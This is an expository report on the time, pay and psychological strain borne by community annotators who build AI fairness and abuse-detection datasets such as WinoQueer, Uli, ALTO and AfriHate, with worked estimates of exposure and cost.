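# The cost and psychological burden of human annotation in community-led AI fairness work

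## How community-led fairness annotation works and where its costs arise

Annotation means reading an item, such as a social media post or a survey answer, and recording a judgement about it or extracting information from it. In research on AI fairness, the items often attack a social group, because testing whether a system treats that group unfairly requires examples of unfair treatment. A community annotator belongs to the group that the material targets. A project is community-led if members of that group started it or direct it, and decide what counts as harm.

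Much of this work goes into bias benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score how far a language model (a program that predicts text) favours stereotypes about a group. Running a benchmark takes only computing time, but writing one requires people to judge which statements about a group are stereotypes, which of them do harm, and to whom. The answers vary from place to place. Beuk and Spanakis (2026) translated an English benchmark of anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes into Dutch for *WinoQueer-NL*, then asked 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people whether they recognised the stereotypes, with six to nine people rating each one. Of 171 stereotypes, 26 failed because fewer than 30% of the raters who had an opinion found them relevant in a Dutch context. The respondents also supplied 22 stereotypes that the English list lacked, including "have blue hair" and "are not fit to be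 parents".

### From survey answer to bias score

The method behind that benchmark comes from *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) and starts with a survey. The researchers asked LGBTQ+ people questions such as "What general anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes or biases have harmed you?" and defined harm broadly, from emotional discomfort to physical violence and lost job opportunities. The consent form warned that the subject might be triggering and told participants they could skip questions or quit. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) repeated the procedure with Jewish respondents.

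Suppose a respondent writes that boys at her school threw coins at her feet and told her that Jews are greedy. (This answer is invented; the test item below is real.) An annotator reads the full answer, which in the actual survey could range from a short phrase to several sentences, and looks for stereotypes. The annotator turns each one into a harm predicate, a short phrase that states the stereotype and can complete a sentence, such as "are greedy" in this example. One answer can yield several predicates, and the researchers discarded answers that yielded none. The annotator reads about the coins and the school even though the dataset leaves them out.

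Next, the researchers correct the predicate's grammar where necessary and put it into template sentences. A test pair consists of a sentence such as "All Jews are greedy" and the same sentence with a contrasting group, "All Christians are greedy." Software then combines the predicate with other templates, names and contrasting groups to make more pairs. The Dutch benchmark has 42,906 pairs from 167 predicates, or about 257 pairs for each, so one badly extracted predicate can spoil a couple of hundred pairs. Not every project generates so many pairs from each contribution. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026), 103 participants reported 430 experiences of bias, from which the researchers formed 387 pairs after removing duplicates.

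The model enters only at the last step. Researchers compare how probable it finds the two sentences of a pair. Whole-sentence probabilities would partly reflect how common the words "Jews" and "Christians" are in ordinary text, so the method, which Nangia, Vania and colleagues, in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), devised, adds up probabilities only for the words that the two sentences share:

score(S) = Σ log P(u | U without u, M, θ), summed over every word u in U

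U is the set of shared words ("All", "are", "greedy"), M is the part that differs ("Jews" or "Christians"), and θ is the model's parameters. A model trained to fill in blanks predicts each shared word from all the other words in the sentence. For models that write from left to right, Felkner, Jang and colleagues adapted the formula to predict each word from only the words before it. "All" then has the same probability in both sentences, so only the words after the group's name affect the comparison.

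The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher value. A score of 50 means the model applies the stereotype to the targeted group and the contrasting group equally often, and a higher score means it leans towards the stereotype. Felkner, Thompson and May tested 20 openly available models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, and found an average score of 69.03. They read this as models being more than twice as likely to apply antisemitic statements to Jews as to non-Jews. That is a loose reading, because a pair counts the same whether the difference in probability is tiny or huge.

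An average score of 50 can also hide wide variation. Across the models that Beuk and Spanakis tested, the mean was close to 50, yet some models favoured the stereotypical sentence in up to 97% of pairs about transgender people and in only 6% of pairs about gay people. The score also may not predict how a model behaves in use. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) used the WinoQueer predicates to test models on a different task, judging whether a stereotype follows from a statement of someone's identity. The two kinds of score were only weakly related (the highest R², the share of variation in one explained by the other, was 0.328). The metric is thus the weaker part of the benchmark. The predicates needed only some rewording for the new task, so the annotators' work can outlast the score for which they did it.

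### Why researchers turned to the affected groups

Most earlier benchmarks collected stereotypes more cheaply through crowdsourcing. They paid workers from the general public, usually through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One crowd-sourced benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 examples covering nine types of bias, including race, religion and age.

Careful proofreading would catch only some of the faults in the results. Felkner, Thompson and May list ungrammatical and nonsensical sentences, stereotypes attached to the wrong group, and stereotypes too vague to test anything. Their more serious complaint is that a crowdworker may write down a stereotype that nobody in the group has ever met, or one that its members do not consider harmful, and nothing in the process would reveal it. Coverage is also incomplete. CrowS-Pairs treats LGBTQ+ identity as a single yes-or-no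 attribute, and StereoSet, another well-known benchmark, includes Christianity, Islam and Hinduism under religion but leaves out antisemitism. The maintainers of CrowS-Pairs now warn on its code page that, because of noise and unreliable data, the benchmark "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models.

A community-sourced benchmark, by contrast, uses what members of the affected group report. Evidence from outside benchmark-building suggests that the choice of people matters. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that annotators' identity and experience shape the labels they give. In one study it cites, annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. It is harder to establish whether community-sourced benchmarks are better. Felkner, Thompson and May call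 WinoQueer specific, well grounded and high in quality, but two of them helped to build it. A community-sourced benchmark is also not necessarily community-led, since a university team can collect a group's testimony and still make every decision itself.

Crowd-sourcing spreads the task over many strangers, most of whom have no personal stake in any given stereotype. In a community-sourced project, a few annotators may read all the answers, and ideally all of them belong to the stereotyped group. Belonging to that group qualifies them for the work but also makes it painful.

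### Where the costs arise

Felkner, Thompson and May report that the vast majority of the human effort in building such a benchmark goes into extracting predicates from free-text answers. This work takes people with relevant experience a long time, so a community-led project without funding either cannot afford it or has to ask annotators to work for free. The annotators also spend hours reading detailed accounts of violence and hatred towards their own community. Felkner, Thompson and May write that this is often triggering for people who have lived through similar things, and "exhausting and depressing" for those whose own experience is less painful. They tested whether the language model GPT-3.5 could do the extraction instead and concluded that it could not.

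They offer no measurements of annotators' distress. As support, they cite paid content moderators, who review material that users or software have flagged on online platforms, and call the two situations "somewhat analogous". The analogy is only partial. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a 2025 study, describes moderators who often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision, sometimes make thousands in a shift, and see graphic images and video as well as hate speech. Survey annotators read only text, and much less of it, but all of it concerns their own group. The comparison alone therefore doesn't show which workers are worse off.

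The phrase "annotation is expensive" combines four different costs, two of which are paid and unpaid time. Paid time, the visible cost, covers wages for annotators and payments to survey respondents. Unpaid time is the same work done without pay, and it appears in no budget. It includes the evenings volunteers spend on the work and the time a respondent spends writing out what happened to her for a survey that pays nothing.

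Organising and training include all the work other than the reading. Someone has to find respondents, take the study through ethics review, write consent forms, teach annotators what counts as a predicate, and check the results. Felkner, Thompson and May found respondents through synagogues, Jewish student organisations, social media and personal networks. Even a project that begins with a finished list needs this kind of work. For the Dutch benchmark, four native speakers who identify as LGBTQ+ checked all 177 translated predicates, and the researchers dropped six as a result. The same four later checked the 22 new predicates, and six other respondents rated how offensive the new ones were.

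The remaining burden is emotional strain. Paying annotators compensates them for their time, but it does not make an account of an assault easier to read. It might help to reduce each person's exposure, meaning how much harmful material they read and how severe it is. Dividing the answers among more annotators does this, but it requires more recruiting and training, and the total amount of reading stays the same.

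### Terms for the psychological effects

Researchers describe the strain in several overlapping terms, most of which come from studies of therapists, social workers and police officers.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis with strict criteria. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2011), a benefits guideline last reviewed in January 2025, reproduces them from the standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR. The person must have been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, by living through the event, witnessing it, learning that it happened to someone close, or having repeated or extreme exposure to its details. Four kinds of symptoms must follow: intrusive memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, negative changes in belief and mood, and heightened arousal, such as poor sleep or constant watchfulness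 for danger. The symptoms must last more than a month and cause significant distress or impairment.

Exposure to such details through electronic media counts only if it is work-related. This clearly covers paid moderators, but it is unclear whether it covers volunteers. Much of what annotators read, including "are greedy", also involves no death, injury or sexual violence, however hateful it is.

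Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that come from contact with other people's suffering. *Secondary Traumatic Stress* (2011), a fact sheet from the US National Child Traumatic Stress Network, defines it as PTSD symptoms after at least one indirect exposure to traumatic material. In *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, Woodhams and Duran (2024) apply the term to people who see only the material and never meet a victim, such as crime analysts and content moderators. They note that the diagnostic manual now covers such reactions under PTSD when exposure is repeated or extreme, while specialists hold that secondary traumatic stress can occur with less exposure. Of all the terms, this one comes closest to the annotators' situation, but it doesn't fit exactly because the suffering they read about is not only other people's. Hatred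 of a group is also directed at the annotator who belongs to it, and an account of an attack may bring back one she suffered herself.

The term vicarious trauma refers more to lasting changes in outlook than to symptoms. According to NCTSN, these changes follow cumulative exposure and affect a person's sense of trust, safety, control, esteem and intimacy. *Compassion satisfaction, burnout, and secondary traumatic stress in UK therapists*, a 2013 study, describes secondary traumatic stress as coming on suddenly and vicarious trauma as developing over work with several clients. An annotator with secondary traumatic stress might have nightmares about one answer, while one with vicarious trauma might come to believe, after some months, that most of her neighbours privately despise people like her.

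Burnout can occur without trauma. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) gives the International Classification of Diseases definition of burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic, badly managed workplace stress, with exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The classification does not treat burnout as a medical condition and applies the term only to work. Tedious items and impossible deadlines could therefore burn out an annotator who never read any abuse. Researchers do not always limit the term to work, and Felkner, Thompson and May cite a study that found burnout among volunteer moderators of identity-based online communities.

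Emotional labour is an effort, whereas all of these are effects. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term in 1983, and *Emotional Labor around the World* (d'Oliveira-Martins, 2014), an interview with her, describes it as evoking or suppressing feeling to have "the right feeling for the job". An annotator does this when she puts her anger aside long enough to decide whether an answer contains one stereotype or two. *What is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong* (City St George's, 2022) points out that in Hochschild's strict sense the labour is paid, and the unpaid kind is "emotion work". Writers on volunteer moderation use "emotional labour" for both. The broader sense, managing one's feelings in order to do a task, suits community annotators better because some of them are unpaid.

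*All Day, Every Day, Listening to Trauma*, a 2025 paper on digital support for people in trauma-exposed work, describes secondary traumatic stress, vicarious trauma and the related term compassion fatigue as theoretically contested, partly because researchers define them in overlapping ways and use them interchangeably. Two studies that both report "secondary trauma" may therefore have measured different things, and their percentages are comparable only if they used comparable questionnaires.

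## Project records: the people, time and labels that community datasets took

Teams that build a dataset usually publish a paper on how they made it, and for community annotation these papers are the closest thing to a record of the labour involved. The teams give exact counts of what they produced, such as sentence pairs, but report labour much less carefully. Readers often have to use the published tables to calculate how much each annotator read.

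### Two survey benchmarks without a record of hours

WinoQueer, the benchmark of anti-LGBTQ+ stereotypes, grew out of a university course on fairness in AI. Felkner and colleagues found its 295 survey respondents through university mailing lists, online chat groups and social media. They sorted the answers by identity group, read them all and coded them by hand, which gave 182 distinct harm predicates. They combined these with 11 sentence templates, 60 names and three sets of pronouns to produce 45,540 sentence pairs.

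Felkner and colleagues used the same method to build WinoSemitism, a benchmark for antisemitism. Their survey was open for about ten weeks in late 2023 and had 203 respondents. The benchmark has 58,816 pairs, more than WinoQueer got from 295 people, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of the work involved. The researchers had a longer list of names this time and used only a random sample of it to keep the benchmark roughly the size of WinoQueer. They could have used more of the names to make it several times larger without anyone reading more survey answers.

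Neither WinoQueer nor WinoSemitism reports how many people annotated the answers, how long this took or what the annotators earned. Both report computing time on graphics processors, which was 2,256 hours for WinoQueer, most of it itemised by model, and around 500 hours for WinoSemitism. Computing clusters log their hours automatically, but someone has to decide to record the annotators' hours.

Reading the WinoQueer survey answers and choosing predicates from them seems to have taken roughly tens of hours. The survey had at least four open questions about harm. If every respondent had answered all four, there would be 1,180 answers, and reading them once, at an assumed minute each, would take about 20 hours. Some respondents will have skipped questions, but choosing a predicate takes longer than reading an answer. The estimate fits the researchers' remark that annotators spend hours reading.

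Neither project measured distress, so their account of the strain rests on experience. The WinoQueer team, who call themselves queer people and allies, did the reading themselves, and there is no reason to doubt that it was painful. But a few readers' impressions can't establish how severe the effect was or whether other annotators would share it.

### Uli: activists as annotators

A team in India kept a fuller record for Uli, a browser tool that hides abusive posts from the people they target. The team needed labelled examples to train the tool to detect abuse. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how activists and researchers labelled posts from Twitter (now X) in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. The annotators identified as women or as LGBTQIA+, and most had worked against gendered abuse or faced it themselves. People like them also helped define abuse for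 the project, so it comes close to being fully community-led.

Much of the work came before the annotators began labelling. Between July and October 2021 the team held interviews and focus groups with more than thirty activists and researchers. Four team members, all of marginalised genders, then spent three months labelling small batches of posts to write the guidelines. They started with a detailed scheme that separated sarcasm from threats and body shaming from transphobia, but cut it down to two questions because the eventual annotators had other commitments. Once agreement within the team passed 0.3 (on the usual scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), they opened the task to the annotators.

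Training added to the annotators' reading, as they worked in pairs to label a hundred posts and discuss their disagreements, and did this two or three times. They were imagining different contexts for the same post, so the team split the main question in two. One version asked whether the post was gendered abuse when directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality, and the other asked the same for when it was directed at someone else. A third question asked about explicit or aggressive language.

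The team paid annotators per post but treated participation as voluntary, so an annotator could stop at any time without breaking a contract. Annotators could skip any question, or all three, and could work on a phone. All are co-authors of the paper except one, who asked to remain anonymous. Arora and colleagues do not give the rate per post, and they say there is little guidance on how to pay experts for this kind of work.

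The budget limited the dataset to roughly 8,000 posts in each language, with three people reading 1,600 of them and one person reading each of the rest. Annotation ran from March to July 2022 and covered slightly fewer posts than planned, with 7,638 in English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil. Because some posts had three readers, the total was about 32,700 readings. That is around 2,000 for each of the sixteen annotators who stayed to the end, or a little less if those who left did part of the work.

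The work was divided very unevenly. An appendix lists how many posts each annotator judged to be gendered abuse under one or both of the first two questions. One English annotator's total was 179, and one Hindi annotator's was 1,725. Arora and colleagues warn against reading such figures as differences of opinion, since people labelled different numbers of posts. The raw count is still the relevant measure of exposure, and it is rarely available for individual community annotators. The Hindi annotator had read almost ten times as many posts that they considered abusive as the English annotator had. If the team had also asked people how they felt, it could have compared the answers with these totals.

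It did not report doing so, and the paper does not describe any psychological support. The closest thing to evidence on wellbeing comes from Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues (2024), whose *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* describes a competition that used the Uli data. They write that the early focus groups described fatigue, panic and anxiety, with fatigue the most prominent. These were reactions to online harassment, before the labelling had begun. Still, the finding suggests that people recruited from this community may start the task already worn down by the kind of post they are about to read.

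### How builders choose what people read

Most posts on any platform are harmless, so labelling random samples takes up annotators' time and finds little abuse. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) found 17 cases of gender-based abuse in a representative sample of 45,000 Kenyan items that other researchers had labelled, or about one in 2,600. Dataset builders therefore filter posts before annotation, and the filter largely determines how much abuse each annotator will read.

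The Uli team began by collecting 1.3 million posts. It searched for slurs that activists had listed, gathered posts by known abusers and added replies to prominent women. Most of these posts were still not gendered abuse, so the team used stratified pooling. Several language models trained on older datasets of hate speech, misogyny and offensive language scored every post for how likely it was to be abusive. The team sorted the posts into ten bins by average score. It then drew posts at random from every bin, taking 400 from each of the two end bins, 1,000 from each of the middle four and 800 from each of the others.

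Half of the 8,000 posts came from the middle of the range, where the models disagreed or were unsure and human judgement adds most. Another 2,000 came from the three lowest bins, so that annotators could still see abuse in forms the older models don't recognise. Tamil had too few posts to fill ten bins, so the team drew 4,000 from the lower half of the range and 4,000 from the upper half.

In active learning, a model uses the labels people have already given to select the next items for them to label, whereas stratified pooling selects items once, before anybody reads them. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the technology non-profit Meedan, used active learning to build ALTO, a dataset of gender-based abuse in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Their partner civil society organisations in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria ran tiplines, to which people could forward abusive messages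 they had come across, and drew up keywords for searches on X. The tiplines and searches produced a pool of 19,136 items.

For each language the plan was to have two annotators and an expert to settle their disagreements, all of them women and native speakers. Before they labelled anything, a researcher on content moderation trained them to recognise signs of trauma, to approach the material in less harmful ways and to look after themselves. The selection then went as follows:

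1. For the first batch, of 50 to 100 items per language, software grouped the pool into clusters of similar texts and drew from across the clusters, so that the annotators saw a wide variety.
2. For the second batch, of 100 to 137 items, it compared unlabelled items with labelled ones and picked some of the most similar and some of the least similar.
3. From the third batch on, the researchers trained a language model on all the labels so far and had it predict labels for the rest of the pool. They chose items on which the model was least certain, together with items that looked unlike its training data.
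4. The annotators labelled the new batch, the researchers retrained the model, and the cycle continued until they had used up a budget of about 1,000 items per language.

The measure of uncertainty in the third step is normalised entropy:

E(x) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives label i for item x, the sum runs over all labels, and K is the number of labels. The entropy lies between 0 and 1. With two labels, a 50/50 split gives an entropy of 1 and puts the item at the top of the list. A 90/10 split gives about 0.47, and complete certainty gives 0. Annotators therefore see few items that the model already labels with high confidence.

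Both techniques use a machine for the first screening, but Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) used people in *AfriHate*. They built datasets of hateful and abusive tweets in 15 African languages and found that keywords alone often failed to find such tweets. Most of the Hausa tweets they collected were neutral, partly because a word like *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For eight of the languages, they added a round of pre-annotation, in which annotators picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive. Three annotators then labelled the selected tweets in full.

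Pre-annotation adds reading, but the alternatives have drawbacks too. Muhammad and colleagues consider active learning "not ideal" for hate speech in under-resourced African languages. They don't test this, but the concern is plausible, because a model that handles a language poorly may be confidently wrong about a local insult, and items on which the model is confident never reach a human. The existing detectors that Zhang and colleagues tried on their Swahili data caught less than half of the abuse. ALTO's selection did not depend on those detectors, since its models were trained on the annotators' own labels, but only a few hundred labels were available in the early rounds.

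### Fewer items, but a larger share of abuse

Zhang and colleagues describe active learning as a way to reduce both the cost of annotation and the potential harm to annotators, because people label fewer items. The annotators labelled 3,022 of the 19,136 items in the pool, or 16%, which supports the claim about cost. Whether active learning also reduced the potential harm depends on what those items contained.

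The researchers' experiments used 2,117 ALTO items on which the annotators at least broadly agreed or the expert settled the matter. About 42% of these, or roughly 900, were abusive, though the share among the remaining ALTO items may differ. In the four older datasets that the researchers combined for comparison, the share was about 7%. At that rate, annotators would have had to read about 12,000 items to find 900 abusive ones. By this measure, selection spared them about 10,000 items, nearly all harmless, but did not reduce the number of abusive items they read.

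If the budget instead fixes the number of items, a random sample of 2,117 at the older rate would contain around 160 abusive ones, so active learning multiplies the annotators' exposure by more than five. The comparison most favourable to active learning would be with a random sample large enough to train an equally good detector. If that sample had to contain more than 900 abusive items, active learning would reduce exposure to abuse. Zhang and colleagues did not train a detector on a random sample, so their results do not test the claim about harm.

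One project gave keyword and random samples to the same annotators. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria to study how people talk about gender, kindly or not. For each country they drew 1,500 comments by keyword, 1,500 at random and 200 from comments without any of the keywords. The annotators judged 66% of the keyword comments to be about gender, against 24% to 35% of the random ones, depending on the country. About 5% of the random comments were negative about gender, compared with about a third of the rest of the sample, nearly all of which was drawn by keyword. "Negative" is a broad label that includes patronising praise and remarks such as "real men don't cry" as well as slurs and threats, so the figures overstate the amount of serious abuse, but they do show how strongly a keyword list concentrates negative comments.

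The Twi data in AfriHate is the extreme case. The researchers searched for tweets by keyword and by the accounts of people known for abusive posts, then ran a round of pre-annotation. They ended up with 3,901 tweets, of which only 180 were neutral. Every tweet needed three labels and three people annotated Twi, so each of them read all 3,901 tweets, about 95% of which were hateful or abusive.

Experiments on exposure would be needed to tell whether that is worse for a reader than the same 3,700 tweets scattered among tens of thousands of harmless ones. Harmless items might give some relief, or they might only prolong the job. Active learning could also make the work harder, since it favours items that a model can't classify confidently, and these may need closer reading than a plain insult. None of the builders timed or tested this.

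Dataset size also understates how much people read, because most projects have more than one person label each item. The last column below is calculated from the number of labels per item.

| Project | Annotators | Items in the dataset | Readings implied by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uli | 20 at the start, 16 at the end | 23,266 | about 32,700 |
| ALTO | 6, plus 3 experts | 3,022 | about 6,000 |
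| GENDIS | 9 | 9,600 | 28,800 |
| AfriHate | 78 across 15 languages | 90,437 | just under 300,000 |

Uli has more than twice as many items as GENDIS but needed only slightly more reading, because a single person labelled most of its posts. This reduces annotators' exposure to abuse but makes the labels less reliable. Agreement among the Uli annotators was as low as 0.26 for one of the English questions, so a second reader would often have given a different answer. Koch and colleagues had three people read everything, but there were still 306 Nigerian comments that most annotators agreed were about gender and whose tone no majority agreed on. Greater confidence in labels for subjective material like this requires more people to read the abuse.

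Even the last column is too low. It leaves out Uli's training rounds, the tweets that AfriHate's annotators looked through and rejected, and the items that ALTO's experts read to settle disagreements. ALTO's annotators also went back over earlier items after a change in the guidelines, which had been unclear about men insulted with slurs for women. In Uli, an allocation mistake sent a small number of posts to the same annotators twice. Some of the worst material is also missing from the published data. To protect victims, Zhang and colleagues removed posts that expose someone's private details before releasing the dataset, but an annotator had to read each of those posts to label it.

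### One record of hours and pay

Koch and colleagues are the exception in reporting working time, which they put at about 10 to 12 hours per annotator. They report paying their institution's daily rates for short-term consultants, which were about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and between $10.47 and $13.92 in Kenya. If a day means eight hours, an annotator in India earned less than $7 for the whole task. Koch and colleagues published the rates because, they argue, readers should be able to see the conditions under which a dataset was made. Muhammad and colleagues say that they paid more than the minimum wage and that annotators were free to quit, which is reassuring but harder to check.

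The reported 10 to 12 hours per annotator may cover only part of the work. Each annotator labelled 3,200 comments, which would mean spending 11 to 14 seconds on each. This is possible for short comments, many of which need only a quick "not about gender". But the project ran in two rounds, and a table caption still refers to 1,000 comments per country, apparently from the first. If the reported hours also cover only that round, annotators spent 36 to 43 seconds per comment. At that pace, the full task would have taken 32 to 38 hours, about three times the reported figure.

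At the two paces, Uli's 2,000 readings per person would take somewhere between 6 and 24 hours, spread over five months. That is a small job by the standards of paid content moderation, but the estimate is very rough because Uli's annotators answered three questions about each post and came from activism or research, with other demands on their time. Some AfriHate annotators read far more. Five people supplied three labels for each of the 21,092 tweets in its Swahili dataset, an average of more than 12,000 readings per person. At the slower pace, that would take each of them about 150 hours, and more than half of the tweets were hateful or abusive.

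GENDIS is not community-led, and its annotators are only partly community annotators. A team based at the World Bank and several universities designed it and recruited six women and three men through professional networks, each a national of the country in question. The annotators received a content warning and could take breaks, mark a comment as unsure or contact the team about distressing cases. The study had no formal ethics review, and Koch and colleagues did not measure distress. The best record of hours therefore comes from people whose relation to the abuse was more mixed than in Uli or WinoQueer, and there is no record of how they felt to compare it with.

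### People who left

Twenty annotators started on the Uli dataset and sixteen finished. Nineteen signed on for a particular language: seven for English, six for Hindi and six for Tamil. Five English, six Hindi and five Tamil annotators remained at the end. Vaidya and colleagues give a total of eighteen for the same dataset. They may have counted everyone whose labels remain in it, since the Uli team discarded the work of people who left before completing their training, but neither paper explains the difference.

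Dropouts left fewer posts with at least three readers. English, which lost two annotators, ended up with 1,119 such posts against a target of 1,600, while Hindi, which lost none, had 1,577. The team could measure agreement between annotators only on posts with several readers, and it also used these posts to test its models. To guard against dropouts, it had assigned some posts to more than three people, which exposed more annotators to each of those posts. In Tamil, 403 posts ended up with four to six readers.

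ALTO replaced one of its Swahili annotators after the second batch, when she had labelled at most 187 items. All the annotators had been through the trauma training by then. One annotator leaving while the others stayed is too little evidence to judge whether the training worked.

Neither team says why anyone left. Distress is one possible reason, but Arora and colleagues mention others that could explain it equally well, such as differences in people's available time, devices and familiarity with online work. A low dropout rate would be just as hard to interpret, because people who care about the cause may finish a task that is hurting them, especially if a friend would otherwise have to do their share. Piece rates complicate this further, since people who need the money have a reason to continue, while others can drift away unnoticed.

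Asking people why they are leaving would take little effort, but answering has to be optional, because a person who quits over painful material may not want to discuss it with the team that supplied it. A jointly written paper is also not a natural place for complaints. Uli's annotators had the unusual advantage of being authors of the published record, but anyone who found the project badly run would have had to say so in a paper written with the people who ran it.

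A larger gap is the absence of unpublished projects. All the datasets described here were finished, and all had a university, an established organisation or a grant behind them. A volunteer group that ran out of money or energy halfway through would have no dataset to release and little reason to write a paper, so the groups that found the work too much are the least likely to appear in the record.

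## Budgets and funding: what the work costs and why unfunded groups struggle

The Uli team has not published what its labels cost, but its plan contains enough numbers for an estimate. The planned 8,000 posts in each of three languages, a fifth of them with three readers, come to 11,200 readings per language, or 33,600 in all. The wage bill is then:

cost = readings × seconds per reading ÷ 3,600 × hourly pay

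Assuming that each reading takes 45 seconds, enough for a short post and three questions, and that annotators earn $15 an hour, the planned labelling would take 420 hours and cost $6,300. Each of the sixteen annotators who finished would read 2,100 posts in about 26 hours and earn just under $400. The actual total was about 32,700 readings, which would cost about $6,130.

Changing the two assumptions matters far more:

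| Hourly pay | 15 seconds per reading (140 hours) | 45 seconds per reading (420 hours) | 2 minutes per reading (1,120 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.55 | $77 | $231 | $616 |
| $15 | $2,100 | $6,300 | $16,800 |
| $75 | $10,500 | $31,500 | $84,000 |

The lowest rate is $0.55 an hour, based on the GENDIS project's $4.40 for an eight-hour day in India. The highest is $75 to $100 an hour, which one dataset builder offered medical experts to label radiology data and still had trouble finding any. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed that builder and 29 others who had built datasets with fairness in mind for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*.

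Across the table, the cost varies eightfold with time and more than a hundredfold with pay. The cost of a community dataset therefore depends mostly on how much the annotators' knowledge is judged to be worth. An activist who has dealt with gendered abuse for ten years is also an expert, but her pay isn't pushed up by hospitals competing for her time.

### A project with known wages

*Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) reports pay and hours for a dataset that records whom a text attacks, defends or blames. The researchers hired four part-time workers through a staffing agency at $15 an hour. Each worked roughly 20 hours a week for eight weeks, for a total of about 640 hours, or $9,600. Some of the material was unpleasant, including posts from misogynist forums and from accounts that supported ISIS. The researchers interviewed candidates and chose these four,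 who were not community annotators, for how clearly they could explain their reasoning.

The $9,600 paid for labels on 1,838 texts, about a thirteenth of the number that Uli planned. With two annotators per text, the minimum, each reading cost about $2.60, compared with 19 cents in the Uli estimate. Most of the difference comes from the number of ratings each text needed. Texts mentioned an average of 7.5 people, groups or topics, and annotators rated each topic on one scale and each person or group on three. The final dataset has 26,779 scores, each averaged over at least two people's ratings. Annotators were therefore paid for an average of at most 43 seconds per rating, close to the 45 seconds allowed for a whole post in the Uli estimate.

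A detailed labelling scheme is very expensive. Friedman and colleagues had to discard most of the text they had collected because each item took so much effort to label. If the Uli team had kept its detailed early scheme and each reading had cost $2.60, the planned labels would have cost nearly $88,000. The dataset was probably affordable only because the team simplified the scheme.

### The hours around the labelling

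Labelling may well cost less than the work around it. The next table adds that work to the Uli plan. The first five tasks and most of the headcounts come from the project's own record. Group discussions and counselling are additions that a careful project might make. The hours are guesses, and so is the price of counselling.

| Task | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 33,600 readings at 45 seconds | 420 | $6,300 |
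| Interviews and focus groups | 30 participants, 90 minutes each | 45 | $675 |
| Writing the guidelines | 4 people, 5 hours a week for 13 weeks | 260 | $3,900 |
| Training | 16 people, 3 rounds of 100 posts, each with an hour's discussion | 108 | $1,620 |
| Coordination | 1 person, 8 hours a week for 22 weeks | 176 | $2,640 |
| Group discussions during labelling | 16 people, an hour a month for 5 months | 80 | $1,200 |
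| Counselling | 16 people, 3 sessions each at $75 | 48 | $3,600 |
| Total | | 1,137 | $19,935 |

On these assumptions, labelling accounts for less than a third of the cost. The total leaves out translating the guidelines into Hindi and Tamil, building the labelling website and collecting the posts. Collection can be slow, manual work. Zhang and colleagues describe how, for ALTO, someone typed each keyword into X's search bar and scrolled through the results while a script saved them. Zhao and colleagues interviewed someone who spent two years downloading data by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection.

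A small group that raises $6,300 will probably spend it on labels, because it has to deliver them. The organisers then write the guidelines and coordinate the work in their evenings, and the annotators train and hold discussions unpaid. The group is likely to drop counselling, the only item that volunteers can't cover, because it needs an outside professional. If the group pays annotators $15 an hour for 420 hours of labelling, but they also spend 188 unpaid hours on training and discussion, they effectively earn about $10.40 an hour.

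Without funding, the same project needs 1,089 hours of volunteer time, excluding counselling. Five people each giving four hours a week would need more than a year. *Queer In AI* (2023), a case study of a volunteer-run organisation for queer people in AI research, surveyed the organisers and found that lack of time was by far their most common difficulty, at 70%. These organisers run events and programmes rather than annotate data, but a community annotation project would have to recruit from much the same pool.

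The organisers also reported benefits. In the same survey, 85% said that volunteering had let them help communities they care about, and 75% said they had become part of a community that brought them joy. Sorting abuse alone at home offers much less company than organising a workshop, so a group that can run its events on goodwill may not be able to rely on it for annotation. Volunteer work of this kind tends to be mentioned in the acknowledgements but left out of the accounts. When Queer in AI (2025) published the proceedings of its first archival workshop, the organisers thanked volunteers for "countless hours".

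### How one project paid activists and journalists

Funded projects also leave some of the work unpaid. For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Cruxên and colleagues ran online workshops in which activists, journalists and researchers labelled news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The participants were community annotators only in a loose sense, because they shared an interest in the subject rather than a single identity.

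The researchers did not pay the 50 people who came to the first workshop. They saw it as an introduction, and 113 people had registered, more than their universities could easily pay. At the later rate of $60 per person, paying the 50 attendees would have cost $3,000.

For the next round, participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and those who led a small group received $100. Twenty-eight people then continued labelling at home. Each received $40, plus $50 to $150 for labelling five or more articles. The researchers decided against paying solely by the article or by the hour because the work is harder on some people than on others, and they did not want to reward only volume.

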